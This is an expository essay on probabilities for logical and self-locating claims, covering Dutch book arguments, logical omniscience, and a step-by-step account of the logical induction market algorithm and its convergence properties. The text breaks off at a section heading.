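# Probabilities for logical and self-locating claims: logical induction and anthropic reasoning without the Solomonoff prior

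## What does it mean to give a probability to something already settled?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts. Someone who knows the definition of pi and the rules of arithmetic has everything needed to work out its trillionth digit, but may still not know it. Self-locating uncertainty is uncertainty about who, where or when one is, and it can remain even after a person has learned every fact about the world. Both fit badly into the standard theory of probability, which assigns probabilities to different ways the world might be.

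The two meet in anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions about the world, for example about how many observers it contains, from the fact that one is an observer in a certain situation. Such arguments need credences (degrees of belief, written as numbers from 0 to 1), and some of those credences concern matters of calculation. Some authors take all the credences from the Solomonoff prior, which gives more probability to whatever short computer programs would generate and which no computer can calculate exactly. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, is an alternative for mathematical sentences. A computer can run it, and its credences improve with time but are never perfect. The central question is whether an anthropic argument can use such credences, and the answer depends first on what they mean.

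### Three things one might not know

After someone tosses a coin and covers it with a cup, the outcome is fixed, but a person who has not looked will normally give heads a credence of 0.5. That person can learn the outcome by lifting the cup.

The wiki page *Logical Uncertainty* on the discussion forum LessWrong uses as its main example whether the googolth digit of pi, the one in position 10^100, is odd. A probability of 0.5 again looks right. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks which digit it is and gives each of the ten values a probability of about 1/10. These probabilities are strange because nothing in pi is random, and mathematicians have not even proved that its ten digits appear equally often in the long run. Nor are we missing any observation of the outside world. A long computation would settle the digit, but as far as Yuan knows, nobody has the resources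 to run it.

Finally, suppose someone wakes in one of two rooms that look the same from the inside, with another person in the same condition next door. The person who wakes has the plans of the building and knows what is happening in both rooms, but doesn't know which room they are in. More facts about the building would not help, but a number painted on the inside of the door would. Reading the number is an observation, like lifting the cup, but it doesn't change the description of the building. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) reports the metaphor of a person who has the whole map but does not know where to put the "you are here" arrow.

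In 1979, the philosopher David Lewis described a case of purely self-locating uncertainty. Two gods know exactly which world they inhabit, so they know every true proposition about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. If they found out, they would know more than before, even though they already knew every fact about the world.

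Not everyone accepts that this is a separate kind of information. Wolfgang Schwarz describes a rival account on which every individual has a bare identity, separate from all its qualities, and a complete description of the world includes those identities. A god who had that description would therefore know who he was. The two accounts differ over how to classify the missing information, but on both of them the person in the room lacks it and has to decide how to bet.

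### Credences as prices

In logic, a sentence is a statement in a formal language that is either true or false. A theory is a set of sentences taken as axioms, together with everything that follows from them. The usual theory of the whole numbers is Peano arithmetic. A proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The last line of a proof is a theorem. For any particular digit of pi, either "this digit is odd" or its negation is a theorem.

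One can read a credence as a price. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A person with credence 0.6 in the sentence considers 60 cents a fair price for the ticket, whether buying or selling. Odds express the same credence as a ratio, here 0.6 to 0.4, or 3 to 2 in favour.

Credences are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives three: no credence is negative, a logical truth has credence 1, and the credence that one or the other of two incompatible sentences is true equals the sum of their credences. Some authors apply the second axiom only to the truths of propositional logic, others to every necessary truth. For reasoning within a mathematical theory, coherence requires credence 1 in every theorem.

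The best-known argument for coherence, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person finds acceptable one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone will pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if a sentence S is true, and $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if S is false. A bookmaker sells this person both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one will pay out, so the buyer loses $0.20 whether or not S is true.

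| | Ticket on S, bought for $0.60 | Ticket on not-S, bought for $0.60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| S is true | gain of $0.40 | loss of $0.60 | loss of $0.20 |
| S is false | loss of $0.60 | gain of $0.40 | loss of $0.20 |

If both prices are 0.4, the bookmaker buys both tickets for 80 cents and collects $1, so the loss is again 20 cents. Prices that add up to something closer to 1 reduce the loss but don't eliminate it. With both prices at 0.51, the example in a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the loss is 2 cents. If the prices are coherent, no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss, as John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved in 1955.

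A person can decline to bet, and a careless bookmaker might hand an incoherent bettor a sure gain, so it helps that the argument has a version without money. Pettigrew (2020) sets it out in *Logical ignorance and logical learning* and credits it to James Joyce. Each credence receives a penalty for its distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The square of the distance is one of the penalties the argument allows. Under that penalty, credences of 0.6 in S and 0.6 in not-S receive a total of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether S is true or false. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 receive 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in both cases, so they are closer to the truth either way.

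### Logical omniscience and Savage's digit

The bookmaker who sold those two tickets needed to know only that exactly one of S and not-S is true. Being certain of every theorem is much more demanding. The axioms of probability imply that nobody may be more confident of a sentence than of its logical consequences, so a person who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of every theorem, however long its shortest proof. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. Either "the googolth digit of pi is odd" or its negation is a theorem, so the only coherent credence that the digit is odd is 1 or 0, which rules out the natural answer of 0.5.

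Yuan explains the same result through models. A model of a theory is a mathematical structure in which all its axioms hold. Any coherent credences that give the axioms probability 1 correspond to some probability distribution over models, and the credence in a sentence is the probability that it holds in a model drawn from that distribution. A theorem holds in every model, so its probability is 1. A coherent reasoner can still be unsure of sentences that hold in some models and fail in others. For Peano arithmetic, assuming it is consistent, one such sentence is the claim that it is consistent. The digits of pi are the same in every model, so a coherent reasoner must be certain of them.

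The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of the theory of personal probability, saw this difficulty. He imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi, an example that the philosopher Ian Hacking took up in 1967. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, which would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would "entail paradox".

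Suppose the ticket pays $1 and the bettor can bet on odd or even for 50 cents. Guessing has an expected gain of zero, and knowing the digit guarantees a gain of 50 cents, so the computation is worth running only if it costs less than 50 cents. This reasoning is sensible, but it relies on a credence of 0.5 in a sentence whose coherent credence is 0 or 1. The bettor therefore needs an incoherent credence to work out whether computing the coherent one is worth the expense.

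Hacking replied that the problem is general, and it does arise in much simpler cases than the remote digits of pi. Pettigrew's example is a first-year student who has just learned truth tables and has to check Peirce's Law, the formula ((p → q) → p) → p. The student starts out unsure and grows more confident as each of the four rows comes out true. This does not seem irrational, yet the probability axioms require the student to be certain of the formula before checking the first row.

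Whether the Dutch book argument shows that the student is irrational depends on what counts as a sure loss. At credence 0.5, the student would sell for 50 cents a ticket that pays $1 if Peirce's Law is a logical truth, and is certain to lose 50 cents because it is one. But a bookmaker can plan on that profit only after finding out that the formula is a logical truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a "sure loss" means a loss one could foresee from present knowledge, a person can violate the axioms without facing one, and no general procedure exists for deciding whether a sentence is a logical truth. Someone who has to post odds on a sentence they know nothing about might avoid a loss by luck with an answer of 0 or 1, but 0.5 would reflect the evidence better.

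Many readers will think the two failures are not equally serious, and the arithmetic supports them. Anyone can exploit prices of 0.6 on both a claim and its negation, whereas exploiting a price of 0.5 on a theorem requires a proof. Logical induction builds on that difference by limiting how much computing the bookmaker may do.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, restate Savage's challenge as the problem of representing uncertainty so that one can learn from mere thinking or computing. Authors often hedge about whether the resulting numbers are probabilities. *Math for AI safety* (2026), for example, refers to "something like probabilities" for statements that an agent has not yet proved or disproved. How much that qualification matters depends on how one repairs the axioms.

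### What Bayes' theorem takes for granted

Logical omniscience also enters ordinary scientific reasoning, through the rule for learning from evidence. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, Bayes' theorem is

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e).

The term P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. As noted on LessWrong, calculating it requires knowing what the hypothesis implies, which can take years to work out. Einstein's theory of gravitation is the standard example. Astronomers already knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, so P(e) and P(e | h) were both 1, and Bayes' theorem gives P(h | e) = P(h), which means the anomaly did not make the theory more probable. Yet physicists rightly took the anomaly as support for the theory. Pettigrew discusses Daniel Garber's explanation, which is that physicists had learned the logical relation between the theory and the anomaly.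 A logically omniscient physicist would have known that relation from the start.

David Corfield gives a numerical example of this in a comment below Yuan's post. You have worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and you are 50% sure of it. A friend then tells you that if you set the height to zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. A correct formula must pass this test. Suppose you had assigned probability 0.1 to the formula being wrong but still passing. Then your credence that it would pass was 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and your new credence in the formula is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83%. This update follows Bayes' theorem, but a coherent reasoner would have had 0 or 1 in place of 0.6, because whether the formula passes is a matter of algebra.

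Anthropic arguments have the same weak point. They rely on the probability that an observer like oneself exists, given some theory of the universe, and finding that probability requires calculating what the theory implies about observers.

### Is logical uncertainty a different kind of thing?

People disagree about whether logical uncertainty differs from ordinary uncertainty. Those who think it does argue from possible worlds. We can describe a consistent world in which the coin under the cup fell the other way, but if the googolth digit of pi is odd, there is no consistent world in which it is even. This matters because the standard way to learn a fact is to discard the worlds where it is false and rescale the probabilities of the rest, which gives P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). Suppose A is some unproved conjecture and B is the claim that the digit is even. If the digit is in fact odd,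 P(B) is zero for a coherent reasoner and the formula becomes 0/0. Yet a person who does not know the digit would like to answer that its being even does not change the probability of the conjecture.

A more dramatic argument on LessWrong starts from the fact that in classical logic anything follows from a falsehood. Whichever parity is false therefore implies, among other things, that the bettor will win $1 billion, so a bettor who gives it credence 0.5 should value the bet at half a billion dollars or more. I doubt many people will find this persuasive as it stands, and it is flawed because the same false parity also implies that the bettor will lose $1 billion, so the reasoning supports every valuation equally. The bettor also can't carry out the derivation without first learning which parity is false. Only the narrower point about 0/0 survives.

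The other side holds that both kinds of uncertainty depend on a person's limited means. The coin has already landed, so its position is as settled as the digit. One person can't see through the cup and the other hasn't had time to compute, though they would need different equipment to find out. Pettigrew makes this view precise using Hacking's notion of a personally possible world, which is one that a person has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other mental activity. A world in which Peirce's Law fails can be personally possible for the student. Looking and calculating then have the same effect, which is to rule out some of these worlds.

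Pettigrew also gives an example that weakens the appeal to consistent worlds. Stokely Carmichael, the American civil rights activist, later took the name Kwame Ture. On the usual philosophical view of identity, no genuinely possible world contains them as two different people. Yet someone who hasn't heard of the name change is missing an ordinary historical fact, and nobody would expect them to work it out by logic. So the lack of a possible alternative is not enough to distinguish mathematical ignorance from ordinary ignorance.

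Mathematical practice also supports this side. Yuan notes that, by the prime number theorem, an untested whole number N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime. For a number near 10^100, that is about 1 in 230. Cryptographers then run randomised tests that a prime always passes and a composite number passes at most a quarter of the time. Ten passes in a row multiply the odds that the number is prime by at least 4^10, or about a million, raising them from 1:229 to more than 4,500:1. Bayes' theorem works here even though the number was prime or composite all along.

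For a single bet, then, 0.5 means the same thing for the digit as for the coin. The difference is in how the probability is updated. Thinking about a covered coin for an hour provides no new evidence about it, whereas thinking about a digit of pi does, and may also settle other mathematical questions the person wasn't trying to answer. A theory of logical uncertainty has to specify how credences should change during this thinking, which the standard theory treats as already complete.

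Uncertainty about which room one is in requires a different extension. Lewis let belief range over centred worlds, each a world with one individual and one time marked in it. The sleeper's single building then yields two possibilities, one for each room. Pettigrew remarks that centred worlds, as the philosopher David Chalmers uses them, are all logically possible, so they cannot represent ignorance of logic. To represent the beliefs of someone unsure of both the room and a digit of pi, we need the marked positions and, separately, something to stand in for the worlds that logic rules out.

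## How does a logical inductor set its prices?

Logical induction keeps every way of labelling sentences true or false until a theorem prover produces something that contradicts it, so it allows for possibilities that logic will eventually rule out. It then runs a market over these possibilities. Each day an algorithm posts a price for every sentence, and simulated traders bet against the prices. The algorithm picks prices at which no trader with limited computing power can keep making money forever. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) first defines a condition on the prices and then constructs an algorithm that meets it. Any prices that meet the condition count as a logical inductor, whatever algorithm produced them.

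### The market and the theorem prover

Garrabrant and colleagues record a reasoner's beliefs in a spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a column for each day, to separate what the reasoner has worked out from what it could work out. The entry for sentence S on day n is P_n(S), the price that day of a ticket that pays $1 if S is true. Prices are fractions between 0 and 1, and a computer program must be able to produce them. The market is the whole infinite sequence of columns. This definition alone doesn't require the prices to be sensible, so a market could price both S and not-S at 0.9 every day.

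The deductive process runs alongside the market. It is a theorem prover that has listed a finite set of sentences by day n and never removes any. In the main example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The deductive process could also be a database to which mathematicians submit proofs for a machine to check. Ideally, the market will price a theorem close to 1 well before the process lists it.

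A world here is any labelling of all sentences as true or false, even an impossible one. On day n, a world is plausible if it makes every sentence on the prover's list true and respects "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives, so that if S is true then not-S is false. The paper calls this propositional consistency. A world in which "the googolth digit of pi is odd" and "the googolth digit of pi is even" are both true is plausible until the prover lists something that connects them, such as the sentence that they are not both true. But a world in which "the digit is odd" and "it is not the case that the digit is odd" are both true is never plausible.

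A computer can carry out these tests on any finite set of sentences by going through a truth table, but no program can test for full consistency with the axioms of arithmetic, which logical omniscience requires. Peirce's Law, which Pettigrew's student had to check row by row, holds in every plausible world from the first day, but its price need not be 1 that early. The plausible worlds are used instead to value tickets that have not yet paid out.

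### Traders and their orders

A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy for each day. The strategy specifies how many tickets to buy or sell on which sentences, depending on the prices up to and including that day's. A trader that sells a ticket receives its price now and owes $1 if the sentence is true. Suppose a ticket on S costs 40 cents and a ticket on another sentence, R, costs 30 cents. Buying three tickets on S and selling two on R then costs 3 × 0.40 − 2 × 0.30 = $0.60. The strategy records this payment together with the tickets, so every trade is worth zero at that day's prices. A trader gains only if its tickets are later worth more than it paid.

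The size of each order is a formula that may contain prices, fractions, addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and division by a number that is at least 1. One of the paper's examples takes the price of one sentence on day 6, subtracts the price of another on day 7, and replaces a negative answer with zero. If the prices are 0.5 and 0.2, the order is for 0.3 of a ticket. All these operations are continuous, so a small enough change in the prices changes the order only slightly. The rule "buy one ticket if the price is below 0.45 and none otherwise" is not a legal strategy because the order jumps from one ticket to none at 0.45. A legal version reduces the order gradually as the price approaches 0.45.

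A trader can profit without any opinion about whether a sentence is true. One of the paper's strategies compares the price of S with the price of not-not-S, then buys the cheaper one and sells the other, in an amount equal to the price difference. If the prices are 0.50 and 0.60, it buys a tenth of a ticket on S for 5 cents and sells a tenth of a ticket on not-not-S for 6 cents. The payouts on the two trades cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps one cent.

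Garrabrant and colleagues consider only efficiently computable traders, whose programs write the strategy for day n in a number of steps that is at most some polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³. Their computing time therefore doesn't grow exponentially. The theory limits the bookmaker by limiting the traders in this way. Polynomial time is a convenient choice, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) call "not crucial to the definition" in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter presentation of the same theory. A stricter limit on the traders would give a market that is quicker to compute but misses more patterns.

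### What it takes to beat the market

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one ticket on it every day. The prover lists the sentence on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, and in a plausible world where the sentence is false, its tickets are worth nothing. That $4.50 is the most it ever risks losing. On day 10 it holds ten tickets, which cost $5 and are now worth $10 in every plausible world, so it is $5 ahead. Its gain then grows by 50 cents a day, reaching $50 by day 100.

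The general definition follows the same reasoning. Take a day n and a world W that is still plausible on that day. Add up the trader's cash and its tickets, counting each ticket as $1 if its sentence is true in W and as nothing if it is false. Do this for every day and every world plausible on that day, which gives the set

{ value in W of all trades up to day n : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W plausible on day n }.

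The trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound, meaning the trader never risks more than some fixed sum while its possible gains are unlimited.

A trader must meet both conditions of the definition to exploit the market. A trader that buys 10 tickets and sells them at a profit, then does the same with 100, then 1,000, and so on, makes money on every batch. But it does not exploit the market, because the amount it puts at risk grows without limit. A trader that makes a million dollars and then stops does not exploit the market either, because its profit is limited.

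A trader can also gain without receiving cash. In another of the paper's examples, neither of two sentences is provable, so tickets on them never pay out, but it is provable that at least one of the sentences is true. A trader buys ten tickets on the first at 20 cents each and ten on the second at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once the prover lists "one or the other", at least ten of the tickets are worth $1 each in every plausible world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead. If it could repeat the purchase indefinitely at those prices, it would exploit the market.

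A market meets the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. Such a market is called a logical inductor.

This criterion is much weaker than the Dutch book requirement, which forbids any sure loss. A logical inductor may lose any finite amount to any trader, and an unlimited amount to a trader that uses too much computing time. Its prices on a particular day can be badly incoherent. The criterion only ensures that an efficient trader cannot make unlimited profits from its mistakes, and a surprising number of theorems follow from that alone.

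### Why suitable prices exist

Each day's orders depend on that day's prices, but the algorithm has to choose the prices in light of the orders. This is circular, and it isn't clear that any prices will work. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sentence that refers to its own price, in effect "my price on day n is below 50 cents". A trader that bought the sentence below 50 cents, when it is true, and sold it at 50 cents or above, when it is false, would gain at every possible price.

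Requiring orders to change continuously with price rules out this trader. An order that changes gradually from buying to selling must be zero at some price, where the trader does nothing. If that price is exactly 50 cents, the algorithm can choose it. The sentence is then false and the ticket is overpriced by 50 cents, but the trader can't profit because it doesn't sell at that price.

Suppose a trader deals in only one sentence. If its order is zero at some price, the inductor uses that price. If the trader would buy at every price, the inductor sets the price at $1, the most a ticket can pay. If the trader would sell at every price, the inductor sets the price at $0. One of these cases must apply, because a continuous order cannot go from positive to negative without being zero in between. The trader cannot gain in any of them, whether the sentence is true or false.

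An earlier form of this step appears in defensive forecasting, which Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer developed in the 2000s for sequences of ordinary events. There too, a forecaster facing a continuous betting strategy can always announce a probability at which the strategy gains nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock, who in 2012 used prediction markets to build a learning algorithm that bets on events. They describe their own result as extending that idea to every sentence of a formal language.

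With many sentences, the order for one may depend on the price of another, so the algorithm can't set the prices one at a time. The proof uses an adjustment rule:

adjusted price of S = price of S + number of tickets on S that the trader would buy at these prices,

where a sale counts as a negative purchase, and any result above 1 or below 0 becomes 1 or 0. Adding tickets to a price is a strange thing to do (the paper admits as much), but it works. If the trader deals in m sentences, a list of their prices is a point in an m-dimensional cube, and the rule moves each point of the cube to another point of the cube. Because the orders are continuous, so is the rule. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one point where it was.

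At that fixed point, the trader buys S only if its price is already 1, since otherwise the rule would have raised the price. It sells S only if the price is 0. It makes no other trades, so it cannot gain in any world, plausible or not.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the fixed point exists but doesn't give a way to find it, and its coordinates may not be fractions. The algorithm, which the paper names MarketMaker, therefore approximates it. It searches through finite tables of fractional prices until it finds one at which the trader's gain on day n is at most 2^-n dollars in every world. Such a table must exist close to the fixed point, because the gain changes continuously with the prices. The daily limits are 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, so the trader's total gain never reaches $1.

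### From one trader to all of them

MarketMaker deals with one trader and the criterion covers infinitely many, so the next task is to combine them into one.

The first difficulty is listing the efficient traders, because in general nobody can tell from a program's text whether it always finishes in polynomial time. The solution is to list every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, the algorithm runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows, and if the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, the order for that day is zero. The resulting list contains only efficient traders and includes each of them at least once.

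Adding up the orders would fail, because one trader's unlimited losses could offset another's unlimited gains. A second procedure, Budgeter, prevents this by giving a trader a budget of b dollars. Before each day's trading, it calculates how much of the budget would be left in each plausible world after all earlier trades, and how much the new order could lose there. If the possible loss exceeds the remaining funds in some world, Budgeter shrinks the whole order until it fits. For example, if a trader has 60 cents left and its order could lose $1.20, Budgeter halves the order. A trader that has lost its entire budget in some plausible world never trades again.

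A budget of b dollars doesn't change the trades of a trader whose losses always stay below b in every plausible world. An exploiting trader's losses are limited by definition, so some whole-dollar budget leaves its trades unchanged. Since that budget isn't known in advance, the algorithm makes a copy of each trader for every b = 1, 2, 3, ...

The third procedure, TradingFirm, pools all the copies. The trader in place k on the list starts on day k, and its copy with budget b has weight 2^-(k+b). The first trader's $1 copy has weight 1/4, for example, and the third trader's $2 copy has weight 1/32. The firm multiplies each copy's order by its weight and adds up the results. A computer can compute this sum even though there are infinitely many copies, because only n traders have started by day n, and all of a trader's copies with large enough budgets place the same order.

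Even if every copy loses its whole budget, the weighted losses add up to only $2. It follows that if some copy is making gains G, the firm's total is at least

2^-(k+b) × G − 2 dollars.

If G grows without limit, so does the firm's total, however small the weight. So if any efficient trader exploits the market, the firm does too, and the algorithm only has to prevent the firm from exploiting it.

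### The daily loop

On day n the whole algorithm runs as follows.

1. The prover extends its list of theorems, which may rule out some worlds.
2. Trader n joins the pool, and each of the n traders produces a strategy, which is a formula with that day's prices still unknown.
3. Budgeter shrinks any order that could exceed its trader's remaining funds in a plausible world.
4. TradingFirm adds up the weighted orders into a single formula.
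5. MarketMaker searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^-n dollars in any world.
6. Those become the prices for day n, the orders go through at those prices, and the next day begins.

A sentence that appears in none of the firm's orders gets a price of 0, and so does its negation if that doesn't appear either. An early price of 0 may therefore mean only that no trader has placed an order on the sentence yet.

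The proof that this is a logical inductor has two steps. First, MarketMaker keeps the firm's lifetime gain below $1, so the firm does not exploit the market. Second, if any efficient trader exploited the market, the firm would too, so no efficient trader does.

Together, the two bounds also limit how much an individual trader can win. Since 2^-(k+b) × G − 2 must stay below 1, G must stay below 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. With a budget of $1, the limit is $12 for the first trader, $6,144 for the tenth, and more than 10^30 dollars for the hundredth. The last limit is finite but too large to give much assurance to anyone who has to rely on the prices in the meantime. Actual winnings may be far smaller than these limits.

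### A trader that buys odd digits

The following illustrative example uses only two traders from the infinite pool, gives them equal weight, and assumes that the prover settles each digit of pi before the next day's trading starts. The digits are the actual digits of pi.

On day n both traders deal in the sentence "digit n of pi is odd", counting from the first digit after the decimal point. The buyer orders nothing at a price of 0.45 or more and one ticket at 0.40 or less. Between those prices its order grows linearly as the price falls, so at 0.43 it orders 0.4 of a ticket. The seller acts as if odd digits were rare. It sells nothing at 0.30 or less, one ticket at 0.40 or more, and an amount that grows linearly with the price in between. The seller's budget is $2.

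At a price of 0.35, the buyer would order one ticket but the seller would offer only half of one. At 0.43, the seller would offer more than the buyer would take. The orders match only at 0.40, where one ticket changes hands. The buyer gains 60 cents if the digit is odd and loses 40 cents if it is even.

| Day | Digit | Price of "odd" | Buyer's result that day | Buyer's total | Seller's remaining funds |
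|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | +$0.60 | $0.60 | $1.40 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.40 | −$0.40 | $0.20 | $1.80 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.40 | +$0.60 | $0.80 | $1.20 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.40 | +$0.60 | $1.40 | $0.60 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.40 | +$0.60 | $2.00 | $0.00 |
| 6 | 2 | about 0.45 or more | no significant trade | $2.00 | $0.00 |

After day 5 the seller has no money left and Budgeter cancels its orders. If MarketMaker tried a price of 0.40 on day 6, the buyer would get its ticket with no seller to offset it, and the pool would gain 60 cents if the digit turned out to be odd. The allowance for day 6 is 2^-6 dollars, or about 1.6 cents, so MarketMaker has to reject that price. It can accept only prices of about 0.45 or higher, because at those prices the buyer orders almost nothing.

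So the buyer's profits raise the price by bankrupting the seller who was holding it down. The algorithm has no step that evaluates the buyer's record and gives it more weight. The full market has infinitely many potential sellers, including richer copies of this one, but their weighted budgets total only $2, so they can't hold the price down indefinitely either.

The buyer was lucky because four of the first five digits are odd. If half of all digits are odd, it gains 10 cents per ticket on average at this price, and the seller would typically last about 20 days. Nothing in the example stops the price from rising to 0.90 on day 6. Preventing that requires another trader that sells whenever the price is above 0.55. With both traders active, the price has to stay between about 0.45 and 0.55. Traders with thresholds of 0.49 and 0.51 would narrow the range further, but they may gain little more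 than a cent per ticket, so they would take longer to exhaust their opponents' money.

A real prover would settle digits much more slowly than the buyer bets on them. After 100 purchases at 40 cents with no digit settled, the buyer would have lost $40 in the plausible world where all those digits are even. Because this possible loss would keep growing, the buyer would not count as exploiting the market, however good its bets. The paper's version of this trader never holds more than one ticket in total on unsettled digits. Checking whether the prover has settled a digit may take too long for an efficient trader, so on day n the trader gives each check at most n steps and treats the digit as unsettled if the check hasn't finished.

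With thresholds of 0.45 and 0.40, the paper's proof shows that if the price kept falling below 0.40, from some day on this more careful trader would be ahead by at least 2.5 cents for every ticket bought, minus $1 for tickets still open. That would be exploitation, so the price cannot keep falling below 0.40. The proof assumes that half the digits are odd in the long run, including on whatever days an efficient rule selects for buying. Nobody has proved this for pi. If some quick method did predict the parity, a trader using it would make money at any price near 0.5, so the prices would have to follow the method instead.

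### Choices that the criterion leaves open

Several parts of the construction are arbitrary. It lists the traders in an arbitrary order, which matters a great deal because each trader has half the weight of the one before it. The weights could also follow a different formula. The paper describes the set of operations that traders may use in their formulas as "somewhat arbitrary".

The choice of fixed point is also open. When every price from 0.45 to 0.55 would satisfy MarketMaker, the algorithm takes the first one its search finds, which could be 0.50 or 0.45 depending on which it tries first. The order of proofs also matters because it determines when tickets get a definite value, and therefore which traders run out of money first. A prover that lists theorems by length of proof and one that lists them in the order mathematicians publish them can lead to different prices on the same day,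 even if both eventually prove the same theorems.

Two people could therefore correctly build logical inductors for Peano arithmetic that, on day 1,000, give different probabilities for the googolth digit of pi, and the criterion doesn't determine which is right. Someone could even overwrite the prices of the first million days with nonsense and still have a logical inductor, because each trader can gain only a finite amount in a finite number of days. This will matter for anthropic arguments, which usually need a credence now rather than in the limit.

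### Running time

The algorithm is computable but too slow to use in practice. MarketMaker searches through price tables with no guidance about where to look. For each table, it computes the firm's gain under every combination of true and false for the sentences in the orders. With 40 sentences there can be more than a trillion combinations, and the number of sentences generally grows as new traders join. Budgeter also has to go through truth tables. The paper describes the running time as "abysmal" but gives no formula for it, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions.

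The other problem, which a faster computer would not solve, is that there is no general way to calculate how long to wait for a good price. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence was a theorem. One could then find out whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching its price. If it is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. If it is not, its price settles somewhere below 1 (Garrabrant and colleagues prove this separately), so for a small enough margin the price will be too low at some point after the deadline. But no program can determine whether every sentence of arithmetic is a theorem, so no program can calculate these deadlines for any logical inductor.

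The algorithm also can't focus its computation on a particular question. Savage wanted a theory that would tell a bettor when computing a digit is worth the effort. Logical induction assigns probabilities to the digit's possible values before it is computed, but it has no procedure for deciding which sentences deserve more work. To get a better price for one digit, a person would have to run the entire market for longer.

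## What is a logical inductor guaranteed to learn?

The logical induction criterion requires only that no efficient trader can make unlimited gains with limited losses. Garrabrant and colleagues derive many good properties from it. Most of the proofs show that if the prices lacked the property, some efficient trader could profit from the lapse again and again, which would violate the criterion. The theorems therefore hold for every logical inductor, regardless of the arbitrary details of its algorithm. They assume consistent axioms, and this section uses Peano arithmetic (PA) as its example. Some of the traders described below switch abruptly between buying and selling, which the rules forbid, but smoothed versions of them make nearly the same trades.

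### Where the prices settle

The first theorem is that every price converges. For each sentence S, the limit

P_∞(S) = lim P_n(S) as n → ∞

exists. Take the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Suppose its price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents. A trader could buy one ticket at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining at least 20 cents per cycle and never risking more than 40 cents of its own money. The swings must therefore stop at some point, though there may be a great many of them first.

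The limiting prices are also coherent, which comes down to three conditions:

- if PA proves S, then P_∞(S) = 1;
- if PA refutes S, then P_∞(S) = 0;
- if PA proves that R and S are not both true, then P_∞(R or S) = P_∞(R) + P_∞(S).

If a theorem's price settled below 1, a trader could exploit it by buying one ticket a day, as with "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. If its negation's price settled above 0, a trader could sell a ticket on the negation every day. For the third condition, suppose R and S settle at 0.30 and 0.40 but "R or S" settles at 0.60. Once the prover has shown that R and S exclude each other, a trader can buy a ticket on "R or S" for 60 cents and sell a ticket on each of R and S for a total of 70 cents. The payouts cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps 10 cents and can repeat the trade every day.

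Coherence in the limit makes P_∞ a probability distribution over all the consistent ways of completing PA, that is, of settling every sentence it leaves open. A logical inductor values unsettled tickets in all the plausible worlds, and either S or not-S is true in each of these, so the limiting prices of S and not-S add up to 1 even if PA can neither prove nor refute S. These prices are therefore not just probabilities that a proof exists. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only on proofs would be a market in provability. In that market, tickets on such an S and on not-S would both be worthless.

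No algorithm can compute these limiting prices. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that no computable assignment of probabilities is coherent over PA. Given such an assignment, a program could label every sentence true or false in turn, always keeping the joint probability of the labels chosen so far positive. The sentences labelled true would form a complete and consistent extension of PA, but Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce one. A program also cannot compute lower bounds that converge to the probabilities, because a lower bound on the probability of not-S gives an upper bound on that of S, and the two bounds together would determine the probability of S to any precision. At best, a program can produce estimates that converge to the right value without indicating how close they are.

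Mercier and colleagues do not discuss logical inductors, but their theorem applies to P_∞ because P_∞ is coherent. By their measure, a logical inductor therefore comes as near to a computable coherent assignment as anything can. They don't think this is near enough for finite beings, for whom "a miss here is as good as a mile". Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they usually know how fast their estimates improve with more data. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their own convergence bounds are poor. If they had proved only convergence and limit coherence, I think the criticism would be decisive.

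### Getting ahead of the prover

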